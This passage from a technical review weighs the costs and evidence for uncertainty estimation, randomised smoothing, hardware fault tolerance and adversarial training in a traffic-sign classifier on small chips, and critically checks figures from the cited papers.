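The number of passes can overstate the delay on a large processor, which has much more idle capacity than a small chip. netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection*, a project blog, reports approximate speeds on an A100 GPU of 750 frames a second for a plain detector, just under 600 for an ensemble and 200 for Monte Carlo dropout.

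Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured the delay on small ARM processors. He studied Bayesian networks, which store a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value. The usual way to run one is to draw a complete set of weights at random, classify the image, and repeat. Klein instead used a method called the probabilistic forward pass, which carries means and variances through the network in one go. If a weight has mean μ_w and variance σ_w², and its input has mean μ_x and variance σ_x², their product has

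$$\text{mean} = \mu_w\mu_x, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \mu_w^2\sigma_x^2$$

provided the two are independent. A weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, applied to an input of exactly 2, gives an output with mean 1 and variance 0.04. Each layer adds up many such products and treats the result as normally distributed, which is only approximately true.

On a Cortex-A72 processor, with ten images at a time, Klein measured:

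| Network | Ordinary | Single Bayesian pass | Bayesian, 30 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.186 ms | 0.742 ms | 734.74 ms |
| LeNet-5, a small convolutional network | 0.754 ms | 10.022 ms | 1,196.42 ms |

On the first network, the single pass was 990 times as fast as sampling the weights at random, but most of that speedup comes from software. Klein compiled and tuned the single-pass version for the processor, whereas the sampled version ran in Pyro, a general research library. Thirty compiled passes of the ordinary network would take 5.6 ms, plus the time to draw the weights, so the method itself probably gives a speedup of about eight times.

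On LeNet-5, an ordinary ensemble of five would take about 3.8 ms at the measured speed, less than half the time of the single Bayesian pass. Some operations take much longer when they have to carry variances. The activation and pooling layers, which take very little time in an ordinary network, took 57% of the running time in Klein's profile of the tuned Bayesian version. The single pass needs less memory, however, because it doubles the number of stored parameters, while the ensemble multiplies it by five. For chips with little computing power and memory, Klein also tested an ensemble whose members share everything except the final layer, with the final layers trained to disagree on unfamiliar images. It was the fastest of the uncertainty methods he evaluated.

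Microcontrollers are more restrictive still. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, attach two or three tiny predictors to a network. Each predicts the output of one layer from the layer before it, and a large prediction error suggests that the image is unusual. This typically adds less than 2% to the arithmetic. Their measurements for a compact CIFAR-10 network on the larger of two microcontrollers were:

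| Method | Program memory | Working memory | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with a simple confidence score | 280 KB | 128 KB | 95 ms | 3.7 mJ |
| Deep ensemble | 680 KB | 176 KB | 125 ms | 4.6 mJ |
| SNAP-UQ | 292 KB | 120 KB | 83 ms | 3.3 mJ |

The ensemble took only 1.3 times as long as the single network, which would be impossible if it ran several full copies one after another, so its members must be smaller or share work. SNAP-UQ took less time than the plain network, most likely because of how its operations were merged during compilation, since its predictors could not have saved time. Lamaakal and colleagues report that neither ensemble they tried fit in memory on the smaller microcontroller. That is plausible, but they list 85 KB of working memory for SNAP-UQ on this chip, which has only 64 KB according to the data sheet they cite. The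 table is better evidence that memory is the first limit on a small chip than of exactly how much time or memory any method needs.

### Conformal prediction

Nearly all the computation for split conformal prediction happens before the camera leaves the factory. Calibrating on 1,000 images takes 1,000 forward passes, done once. After that, a classifier with 40 types of sign needs only 40 comparisons with the stored threshold per image, on top of the millions of multiplications in the network. If the manufacturer already has an ensemble, conformal prediction can use its averaged probabilities with the same negligible extra computation. Versions that keep their coverage under attack can require far more computation, because some of them rely on smoothing.

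A threshold can also adapt while the device is running. In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) keep a short history of recent predictions on a microcontroller and update the threshold after every image. For images, the history covers the last 16 steps, each with 64 features and ten class probabilities. That is 1,184 numbers, or just over a kilobyte at one byte each. They describe the extra arithmetic as negligible beside the forward pass. Because the device never receives the correct labels, the threshold controls how often it declines to answer but does not guarantee how often a prediction set contains the true label.

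### Randomised smoothing

The strength of the provable bound depends on the number of noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the label cannot change as long as the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, stays below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Even if all n copies agree, p is only 0.001 to the power 1/n at 99.9% confidence. The largest provable radius is therefore 1.50σ with 100 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 3.20σ with 10,000, so each tenfold increase in computation adds less than the one before.

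Smoothing an ensemble with 1,000 noisy copies takes 5,000 forward passes per image, because all five members have to classify every copy before their probabilities can be averaged. The compact CIFAR-10 network takes 95 ms per pass on the larger microcontroller, so one prediction would take almost eight minutes and use 18.5 joules. Even LeNet-5, which only reads handwritten digits, would need about 0.4 seconds on Klein's much faster processor.

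The camera can reduce the total to 1,000 passes by running one randomly chosen member of the five on each noisy copy and counting that member's vote. The bound still holds, with p now taken over both the noise and the choice of member, but it applies to the vote rather than the averaged probabilities. The members' disagreement also becomes harder to interpret because they have seen different noisy copies. Each image still takes 95 seconds on the microcontroller, which is too slow for use on the road. Smoothing makes more sense for certifying a classifier in the laboratory or for decisions that can wait.

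### DieHardNet

Some protection against hardware faults needs no extra passes. A neutron from cosmic radiation can briefly disrupt a graphics processor, corrupting a calculation but not the stored weights. *Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the rate at about one error per processor every three to four years. If ten million cars each ran one such processor continuously, they would have roughly 8,000 errors a day in total.

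They made three changes to ResNet44, an ordinary image classifier. They replaced its activation function, which passes on any positive value, with one that caps values at 6, so a corrupted value of 10,000 reaches the next layer as 6. They also moved this cap to directly after each convolution, the operation that does most of the arithmetic. In the usual order, a normalisation step comes before the cap, and corrupted values distort the averages it learns during fault-aware training. Finally, they trained with simulated faults, corrupting blocks of values in the output of a randomly chosen layer for 75% of the images in a batch. Adding these faults doesn't require a second training pass, so training time rose from about 50 to 70 minutes instead of doubling.

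Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, named the design DieHardNet and added a filter for invalid numbers, which a cap does not catch. They also measured what each change contributes. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when they injected faults into the outputs of layers:

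| Changes to the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| Cap at 6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| Cap and fault-aware training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
| Cap and new layer order | 7.73 | 10.48 |
| All three | 5.92 | 7.46 |

Fault-aware training helped more with the new layer order than with the usual one. It saved 1.81 points rather than 1.25 on CIFAR-10, and 3.02 rather than 1.79 on CIFAR-100.

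In their main 2022 result, Cavagnero and colleagues reduced the share of injected faults that changed the predicted label on CIFAR-10 from 37.5% to 3.7%. They injected the faults in software by corrupting individual machine instructions. The tenfold reduction matches what they report for the harsher of their two fault types, in which a whole group of parallel threads returns random values. For the same fault type on CIFAR-100, the reduction was 3.2-fold.

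With a mixture of fault types, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found an even larger improvement on CIFAR-10, where the share of injections that caused mispredictions fell from 10.65% to 0.10%. They made 2,000 injections per configuration, so 0.10% is about two mispredictions, and two more would have halved the roughly 100-fold reduction. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 10.53% to 1.80%.

They then put two graphics processors in a neutron beam for a total of 50 hours, equivalent to about 570,000 years of natural radiation. The gains were much smaller. On the older processor, DieHardNet had 72% fewer mispredictions than the ordinary network. On the newer one, the ordinary network's misprediction rate was 1.19 times DieHardNet's without error-correcting memory and 2.7 times with it. A beam can strike any part of the processor, including parts that software injection doesn't reach. The filter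 for invalid numbers also used 16.4% more registers on the newer processor, which exposed more of the hardware to neutrons.

The claim of no inference overhead is well supported for the 2022 design. Cavagnero and colleagues timed a batch of 200 images at 0.80 seconds before the changes and 0.79 seconds after. Accuracy on undamaged hardware fell from 92.23% to 91.31% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on CIFAR-100. That design did not yet include the filter. On a fully occupied processor, the filter can't run until other operations finish, so it must add some time, even if very little.

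Most injected faults that reached the output left the label unchanged, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues count these as tolerable. DieHardNet had about as many output errors as the ordinary network (44.10% of injections against 46.35%). A fault that alters the probabilities but not the label doesn't change the classification, but in a combined model it could mislead an uncertainty method that uses those probabilities.

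### Range restriction, checksums and triple redundancy

Other methods check the calculation as it runs, without changing the training. One of these, range restriction, records the range of values each layer produces in normal operation and clips anything outside it. It resembles the cap in DieHardNet but can be added to a network after training. Anyone who later fine-tunes the network adversarially should record the ranges again.

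Checksums detect errors using an extra row added to each weight matrix. If the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the extra row is their sum, (4, 6). For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 3 and 7 and the checksum is 10. If a fault turns the 7 into 71, the outputs no longer add up to 10, and the chip can repeat the calculation. Triple redundancy runs every calculation three times and takes the majority result.

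Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues collected overheads for these methods from earlier papers:

| Method | Extra time | Extra hardware | Critical errors covered | Neutron-beam test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | 0.5% | None | 98.96% | No |
| Checksums, first version | 57% | None | 60.00% | Yes |
| Checksums, second version | 23% | None | 87.50% | Yes |
| Fault-aware training with partial triple redundancy | 0% | Three times the area for protected parts | 98.49% | No |

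In the full comparison, every method without a beam test has coverage above 98%, and every method with one has 60% to 93%. This suggests that the test matters at least as much as the method, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods. DieHardNet's figure of 93.22% compares its mispredictions with its tolerable errors. The same experiment gives a reduction of about 63% relative to the ordinary network. Range restriction is still worth adding because its overhead is low.

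Redundancy is also affordable if it covers only the bits that matter most. Storing the top bit of each 8-bit weight three times adds two bits to every eight, or 25% more memory. With a bit error rate of p, the majority of three copies is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

At p = 1%, protecting the top bit of each weight leaves about 0.03% of those bits wrong. In a network with 5.5 million weights, the number of wrong top bits falls from 55,000 to about 1,640. Flipping a bit changes a weight by twice as much as flipping the bit below it, so the top bit causes 75% of the average squared error, and protecting it removes nearly all of that error. Protecting the second bit as well would raise the extra memory to 50% and reduce the average squared error by about 91% in total.

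Reading the extra bits also uses energy. If a lower voltage saves the 30% of memory energy that Stutz and colleagues estimated, but the chip must read 25% more bits, the net saving is 12.5%. The calculation also assumes that the three copies fail independently. Since errors can cluster along memory columns, a designer should put the copies in different columns.

### Can an ensemble double as redundancy?

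Running each of five ensemble members three times would take 15 passes per image. A manufacturer might instead run each member once and treat the members as the redundant copies. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of a fault that makes it give a wrong label, and all healthy members are right. A majority vote is then wrong only if at least three members fail, which happens about 0.12% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance of an event that corrupts all five at once, such as a drop in supply voltage, the failure rate rises to about 1.1%. Adding more members would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the failures.

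How independently the ensemble members fail depends on the kind of fault and on what they share. Separately stored members have different weights, so a memory error normally damages only one of them. If they take turns on the same grid of multipliers, a dead multiplier affects them all. BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing most weights between members, so it gives little protection against memory errors. In Monte Carlo dropout and randomised smoothing, every pass uses the same stored weights, so a flipped weight bit can influence all the results. Both methods tolerate a brief fault during one pass, since it changes only one of 20 answers in Monte Carlo dropout or one of 1,000 votes in randomised smoothing.

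An ensemble's redundancy against random faults is not evidence that it is robust to attacks, because an attacker who targets the average prediction looks for an image that fools all five members together.

If four members give "stop" a probability of 0.9 and a damaged fifth gives it 0, the average is 0.72 and the camera still chooses "stop". If the damaged member returns an invalid number, the average is invalid too, so the camera has to discard such outputs before averaging. A valid but wrong output also creates disagreement, which the ensemble normally treats as a sign of an unfamiliar image. To distinguish damage from an unfamiliar image, the camera can occasionally classify a stored reference image that the members agreed on at the factory. Unusual disagreement on that image suggests a hardware fault, and the check takes only five extra passes.

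## Does adversarial training weaken tolerance to hardware faults?

A combined model is worth the extra computation only if its protections don't weaken each other. Several studies suggest that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to damaged weights. Most of them leave out fault-aware training, so they show how fault-tolerant the sign classifier would be before the manufacturer adds bit errors to its training. They also study quite different kinds of damage, and only some compare the adversarially trained network with an ordinary one.

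### Overfitting as a stand-in for fault tolerance

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with ordinary training, with TRADES, and with Tikhonov regularisation, which in its usual form penalises large weights. They estimated fault tolerance from the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on new ones. A wide gap suggests that the network has partly memorised its training images (overfitting). They reasoned that a network that generalises well spreads its computation evenly over its units, so if a few fail, the rest can compensate.

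They measured these gaps, in percentage points, with an ε of 8 for TRADES on CIFAR-10:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Tikhonov | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.26 | 6.95 | 17.22 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing), convolutional | 8.01 | 4.90 | 8.86 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 8.60 | 3.29 | 8.83 |

TRADES differs clearly from ordinary training only on CIFAR-10. On FashionMNIST the difference is less than a point, which could easily come from variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10 the gap with TRADES fell from 10.97 points at an attack strength (ε) of 4 to 8.19 at an ε of 2, so by this measure mild adversarial training slightly improves fault tolerance.

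The gap is a weak measure in any case, because a network that guesses at random has no gap. The paper's results on differential privacy illustrate the problem. Differentially private training limits each image's influence on the network by capping each image's gradient and adding random noise to the sum. A smaller privacy parameter, ε_dp, means stricter privacy. For a convolutional network on FashionMNIST, the gap was 7.14 points with ordinary training, 4.40 points at an ε_dp of two million and 0.75 points at an ε_dp of 0.49. Duddu and colleagues concluded that privacy improves fault tolerance, but the network with the strictest privacy had a test accuracy of only 76.09%. Tikhonov regularisation gave a slightly smaller gap, 0.69 points, with a test accuracy of 89.43%.

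They also proved an upper limit for the gap of a private network:

$$\text{gap} \le e^{\epsilon_{dp}} - 1 + \delta_{dp}$$

where δ_dp is a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails. At an ε_dp of 0.49 the limit is about 63 percentage points, far above the 0.75 they measured. Once ε_dp exceeds 0.69 the limit passes 100 points, which no gap between two accuracies can exceed, so it says nothing about the other three settings they tried. The evidence for private networks consists of this limit and the measured gaps. Nobody damaged the networks to see what happened.

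### Weights stuck at zero

Duddu and colleagues simulated faults in two networks, one adversarially trained with TRADES and the other Tikhonov-regularised. They fixed randomly chosen parameters at zero, a common model of permanent defects. As the share of zeroed parameters rose from 50% to 90%, accuracy fell by 26.93 percentage points in the TRADES network and by 1.14 in the regularised one.

This difference is large, but it doesn't show that TRADES made the network less fault-tolerant. Engineers use regularisation to improve fault tolerance, so the regularised network may simply have been unusually fault-tolerant. Comparing both with an ordinary network would have settled the question, but the simulation did not include one. The two figures also leave out whatever each network had already lost by the time half its parameters were gone. The camera's memory is supposed to work at a bit error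 rate of around 1%, so damage on this scale would mean the chip had failed.

In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained two versions of a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, one ordinarily and one adversarially with 40-step PGD. They then set a growing share of the weights to zero to simulate faults. The adversarially trained version began to lose clean accuracy at a lower fault rate than the ordinary one, and the gap in accuracy was clear above 20% faults.

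The adversarially trained network averaged 98.35% clean accuracy without faults, 70.41% with 40% of its weights at zero, and 11.80% with 80% at zero, which is close to guessing. With 40% at zero, accuracy had a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs, so some patterns of faults evidently did far more harm than others. Because of this variation, Dangarikar and Merkel describe their results as directional. The adversarially trained networks also trained for five more epochs than the ordinary ones, so the attacks were not the only difference between them.

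Their experiments with pruning are more encouraging. Pruning removes the smallest, least important weights and then retrains the network so that it can adapt, whereas faults remove weights regardless of importance and without retraining. An adversarially trained network that lost 80% of its weights to pruning and 40% of the remainder to faults averaged 72.36%, with only 12% of its original weights left. The unpruned network fell to 11.80% when faults left it with 20% of its weights. An adversarially trained network can therefore work without most of its weights if training prepares it for their absence, which is a reason to expect some benefit from adding faults to the training.

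### Bit flips

A weight stuck at zero is a milder fault than many bit flips. In the 8-bit example from the first section, a weight of 0.01 changes by only 0.01 if it sticks at zero, but flipping its top bit turns it into −1.27. Zeroing does the most damage when it hits a large weight, while a bit flip can make even an unimportant weight harmful.

The remedies also differ. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (Fuengfusin, 2024) treats errors from bit flips as similar to noise added to the weights. The method multiplies each weight by a constant before storage and divides by the same constant before use, which shrinks any error introduced during storage. This raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet50, a common image classifier, by 54 points at a bit error rate of 0.01%. Scaling would not help with a stuck-at-zero fault, because zero divided by any constant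 is still zero.

There is less evidence on adversarially trained networks with random bit errors. *NeuralFuse* (2023), which presents a method for restoring accuracy at low voltage, includes a small test in which networks trained with adversarial weight perturbation had lower accuracy under random bit errors than an ordinary ResNet18. However, adversarially robust networks usually start with lower clean accuracy, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the faults reduced their accuracy more. RESQ's experiments also suggest a loss of fault tolerance.

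Measuring only clean accuracy can miss some of the damage. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes deliberately chosen bit flips that remove much of a network's adversarial robustness while barely affecting its clean accuracy. A manufacturer testing the sign classifier's fault tolerance should therefore evaluate the damaged network on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones.

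### Analog chips

In the most informative comparison, *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) simulated an analog chip that stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory device in a grid. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and the current through each device is its voltage times its conductance. The currents in a column add up, so each column gives a weighted sum without any digital arithmetic. The wires and other components have their own resistance, so the sums are always slightly wrong.

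Tao and colleagues used four networks, two on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. They trained each one ordinarily and against PGD at four strengths, with ε set to 2, 4, 6 or 8. Moving the networks from accurate digital hardware to the simulated grids reduced clean accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Grid size | Ordinary, average | Adversarial, average | Ordinary, worst case | Adversarial, worst case |
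|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 5.38 | 12.44 |
| 64 × 64 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 9.83 | 20.12 |

They summarise the difference as twofold, although the averages give ratios of 1.8 and 1.6. The adversarially trained networks also started with lower clean accuracy, so the difference is even larger when the loss is measured as a share of that accuracy. On both grids the worst case was a network trained at an ε of 4, so the harm did not always increase with the strength of the training attack.

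This result deserves more weight than those from stuck-at-zero faults because it has an ordinary baseline, covers several networks, and concerns moderate damage that a working chip might cause. But analog errors are small and affect every calculation, while errors in the camera's digital memory are rare and sometimes large.

Tao and colleagues also found that the grid's errors made adversarially trained networks more robust to strong attacks computed for accurate hardware. Under PGD, robust accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points when the attack's ε was larger than the one used in training. Under the Square attack, which changes random square patches and uses no gradients, it rose by 20 to 30 points at an ε of 16, but small attacks of this type did more harm on the grid than on digital hardware. These gains probably depend on the attacker having no access to the grid, which somebody who wanted to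 fool the car could get by buying the same camera and testing stickers on it. Earlier work on ordinary networks, which Tao and colleagues cite, found that much of the extra robustness disappeared once the attacker had that access.

### Attacks on the image and the weights together

Random faults are not the worst that can happen to a set of weights. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who can slightly change both the image and every weight. They extended PGD so that each step changes the weights as well as the image:

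$$x \leftarrow \Pi_x\big(x + \alpha_x\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\big), \qquad w \leftarrow \Pi_w\big(w + \alpha_w\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_w L)\big)$$

The projections keep each pixel within ε_x and each weight within ε_w of its original value. The experiments used 100 such steps against small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, over a range of values for ε_x and ε_w.

The adversarially trained network resisted changes to the image but was less robust than the ordinary network to changes in the weights. Training against weight changes also gave little protection against image changes, since a network trained with penalties for sensitivity to small perturbations, but without adversarial images, resisted them only slightly better than the ordinary one.

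To find a remedy, Tsai and colleagues worked out how far an error can spread. Suppose the inputs to a layer are 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker can shift each weight by 0.01. Each output of the layer then moves by at most 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.06. If the weights feeding each unit of the next layer have absolute values that add up to at most 4, the error there can reach 0.24. Suppose the final weights for "stop" and "yield" differ by 2 in total. The margin between the two labels, meaning the difference between their scores, can then shift by 0.48. A network that prefers "stop" by 0.4 could change its answer. For a change of up to ε_N to each weight in layer N of L, before the last layer, the general limit is

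$$\epsilon_N\,\lVert z^{N-1}\rVert_1 \Big(\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}\lVert W^k\rVert_\infty\Big)\,\lVert W^L_i - W^L_j\rVert_1$$

where z^{N−1} is the layer's input, ‖W^k‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit of layer k, and the last factor compares the final weights for labels i and j.

They turned limits of this kind into two penalties, one mainly for sensitivity to the image and one for sensitivity to the weights, and added them to the training loss. The best network combined adversarial training with the weight penalty alone. Its accuracy, summarised over all the tested strengths of the joint attack, was about 24% higher than with adversarial training alone. Some of that improvement may have come from training the networks with the penalty against weaker image attacks, with an ε_x of 0.08 or 0.03 instead of 0.09.

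An attack on all the weights is also much more damaging than random errors of the same size. If a unit has 100 inputs of 1 and an attacker shifts every weight by 0.01 in the same direction, the unit's output moves by 1. If the shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.1. The network that Tsai and colleagues found fragile might therefore tolerate random errors in a low-voltage memory reasonably well.

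### Why the weights might become more fragile

Duddu and colleagues attribute the reduced fault tolerance to overfitting. Their FashionMNIST results fit this explanation poorly, because TRADES hardly increased overfitting there. They also did not vary overfitting separately from adversarial training. One could test the explanation directly by training several networks against the same attack with different amounts of data, then injecting the same faults into each. If overfitting is the cause, the networks trained on more images should lose less accuracy.

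They also point to a wider spread of weights. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.125 for the TRADES network and 0.032 for the regularised one. On FashionMNIST, it was 0.179 and 0.024. They give no figures for ordinary training. Even with those figures, the spread would be hard to interpret, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by four makes the standard deviation four times as large without changing the share of the output that a zeroed weight removes. The danger comes from uneven weights. If a unit has four equal inputs, each with a weight of 1, losing one weight removes a quarter of the output. If the weights are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, losing the largest removes 62.5%.

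The limits on error growth are a weak explanation for a similar reason. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on weight changes alone, again finds that large weights in later layers allow errors to grow. But doubling the last layer's weights doubles the margin as well as the possible error from earlier layers, so those errors are no more likely to change the network's prediction. Large weights matter only if they increase errors more than they increase the margin.

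Tao and colleagues came closest to measuring this. In the later layers of their adversarially trained networks, the useful signal was weaker relative to the error from the analog grid. Those layers also responded less strongly to real images, relative to the size of their weights, and the activation functions filtered out less of the error. Because these measurements come from the same networks that lost more accuracy, amplification of errors is the best-supported explanation. Not all of the measurements are strong evidence, however. One measure of how well a signal passes between the last two convolutional layers averaged 0.1304 after adversarial training and 0.1325 after ordinary training, a difference of less than 2%.

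The remaining explanation is that adversarial training leaves the network at a point where the loss rises steeply when the weights change. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, studied this in a model with two classes and a single layer of weights w. When an attacker can move the input x by a distance r, the loss for one image with label y (1 or −1) becomes

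$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-y\,w\cdot x + r\lVert w\rVert)\big)$$

The first term in the exponent is linear in w. The second term, the attacker's contribution, is curved because moving w at right angles to itself makes w longer. At the minimum, the loss has a curvature of r/(2‖w‖) in every direction at right angles to w. With weights of length 5, the curvature is 0.05 for an r of 0.5 and 0.1 for an r of 1, so a stronger attack in training gives a sharper minimum.

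The proof holds only if the loss reaches its minimum for every image separately, which requires w/‖w‖ = yx/r. The left side has length 1, so r must equal the length of x. An attack of that size is strong enough to erase the image, and real attacks are much smaller.

Experiments by Yamada and colleagues therefore matter more than the theorem. They found that stronger training attacks gave a sharper loss surface in ResNet18 too. Because they measured the loss on attacked images, their result suggests that damaged weights would reduce robust accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy on ordinary signs.

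Pranto and colleagues reduced sharpness during training with a Hessian penalty, which made networks somewhat less vulnerable to bit flips. This supports a link between sharpness and vulnerability to faults, but they did not start from adversarially trained networks. If sharpness makes those networks fragile, the same penalty should help them more than it helps ordinary ones. Comparing the two would take fairly little compute with the last-layer version of the penalty.

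## Can one network be trained to withstand both attacks and faults?

If adversarial training leaves a network whose loss rises steeply when its weights change, an obvious remedy is to disturb both the images and the weights during training. The sign classifier would then learn to recognise attacked images even when its weights are slightly wrong. The effectiveness of this method depends on how large the weight changes are, when training introduces them, and whether they are random or chosen to do the most harm.

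### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, search for a harmful change v to the weights w in addition to a harmful change to each image:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'} L(w+v,\,x_i',\,y_i), \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert w_l\rVert$$

Here x′ᵢ is an attacked version of image i, within the usual limit ε. The limit on v is set separately for each layer l, relative to the size of that layer's weights. With γ = 0.01, the change to a layer's weights can be at most 1% of their size. A fixed limit would make little sense, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 usually leaves the network's output unchanged. The attack changes each image separately, while the whole batch shares one change to the weights.

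Each training step has four parts:

1. PGD attacks the images in ten steps, using the intact weights.
2. One gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the attacked images.
3. Training computes the gradient at these worse weights and applies the update.
4. It then subtracts v to undo the deliberate damage.

Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 4, so the weight vector has length 5 and v can have a length of 0.05. If the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), adding v changes the weights to 3.03 and 4.04. If the gradient there is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the update gives 2.93 and 3.84. Subtracting v leaves 2.90 and 3.80. The original weights have been updated using the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss, which steers training towards flatter regions.

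On CIFAR-10, this raised the best robust accuracy of an 18-layer network from 52.79% to 55.39% under 20-step PGD with ε of 8. Training took about 8% longer, which is consistent with adding one pass to the existing 11. Taking five or ten weight steps instead of one made almost no difference. Under AutoAttack, a larger network improved from 52.60% to 54.04% but lost half a point of clean accuracy, while the TRADES version improved from 53.08% to 56.17% with slightly higher clean accuracy.

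Much of the benefit of weight perturbation comes from preventing overfitting to the attacked training images. Without it, the 18-layer network's robust accuracy peaked at around epoch 103 and fell to 44.44% by epoch 200, whereas with it the accuracy was still 54.73% at the end. These figures all measure resistance to attacked images with undamaged weights, and the small test in *NeuralFuse* gives no sign that this resistance also brings fault tolerance.

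### When weight perturbation is too strong

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, varied the size of the weight change from an eighth of the usual limit to eight times the limit. Small changes improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones reduced it significantly. They attribute this to the network using some of its capacity to resist the weight changes, which leaves less for resisting attacks. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness do not help each other, and that weight perturbation works mainly because it suppresses overfitting.

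They then found that overfitting disappeared when they chose the weight change v to raise the loss only on attacked images that the network already handled well. Targeting difficult images instead failed to prevent overfitting and lowered robust accuracy. Their method therefore ignores any image with a loss above a threshold when choosing v. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct label. At that threshold, an attacked image of a stop sign would count if the network gave the correct label a probability of 60%, but not if it gave 5%.

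With the same 18-layer network, Yu and colleagues measured 52.32% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training, 55.54% with adversarial weight perturbation and 58.55% with their own method. The last improvement may be smaller than it looks, because on a larger network their method's lead over adversarial weight perturbation fell from 4.3 points under 20-step PGD (62.87% against 58.57%) to 0.8 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss (56.62% against 55.78%). Their method also takes up to ten weight steps per batch, so it needs up to 21 passes instead of 12, though it stops early once every image exceeds the threshold.

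### Worst-case changes and random bit flips

Adversarial weight perturbation damages a network by moving nearly every weight slightly in a coordinated direction. By contrast, random bit errors at a rate of 1% leave about 92% of 8-bit weights unchanged but change a few of the rest by a large amount.

The overall amount of damage also differs. For 8-bit weights between −1.27 and 1.27, the root-mean-square error at a bit error rate p is

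$$\Delta\sqrt{p\,(1+4+16+\dots+4^{7})} = 0.01\sqrt{21{,}845\,p}$$

which is about 0.15 when p is 1%. If the weights are spread evenly over the range, their own root-mean-square size is 0.73. The bit errors therefore amount to a change of about 20%, compared with 0.5% to 1% in adversarial weight perturbation. If most weights are close to zero, as is common, the relative change is larger still.

Wu and colleagues also tried random weight changes in adversarial training. Robust accuracy hardly improved for changes of up to 30% of the weights' size, and it began to fall at 60%. This is still rather encouraging for the sign classifier, because random changes about as large as those from a 1% bit error rate did not noticeably reduce robust accuracy. However, that noise was spread over all the weights, and a few large bit errors might be harder to train with.

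In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared training with worst-case weight changes and training with random ones, as preparation for random noise in use. They trained on ordinary images, so their results concern fault tolerance only. For the worst-case changes they used sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes one step towards higher loss before each update, much like adversarial weight perturbation without the attacked images. This gave the best accuracy when the noise in use was small, but it performed poorly when the noise was large, because the gradients at the perturbed weights became too small to learn from.

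They set the standard deviation of their random noise relative to the largest weight in each filter, and their main comparison goes up to 0.07. On roughly the same scale, a 1% bit error rate is 0.12. The camera is therefore in the range where training with random errors works better, even allowing for the difference between smooth noise and bit flips.

The noise used in training should probably also be stronger than the noise expected in use. Jacobson and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with these results:

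| Noise in training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise 0.05 | Accuracy at noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.31% | 56.21% | 47.09% |
| 0.05 | 78.69% | 70.43% | 56.55% |
| 0.07 | 77.17% | 70.51% | 59.39% |
| 0.08 | 77.05% | 70.96% | 61.36% |

Training at a noise level of 0.08 gave two points more accuracy at 0.07 than training at 0.07 did. The gain at 0.05 is small enough that it could be chance. Raising the noise gradually during training also helped, which fits with how Stutz and colleagues delayed bit errors until the network had started to learn.

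### RESQ

In *RESQ*, Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026) train a network against attacks and random bit flips in successive stages. They start from an ordinary network trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

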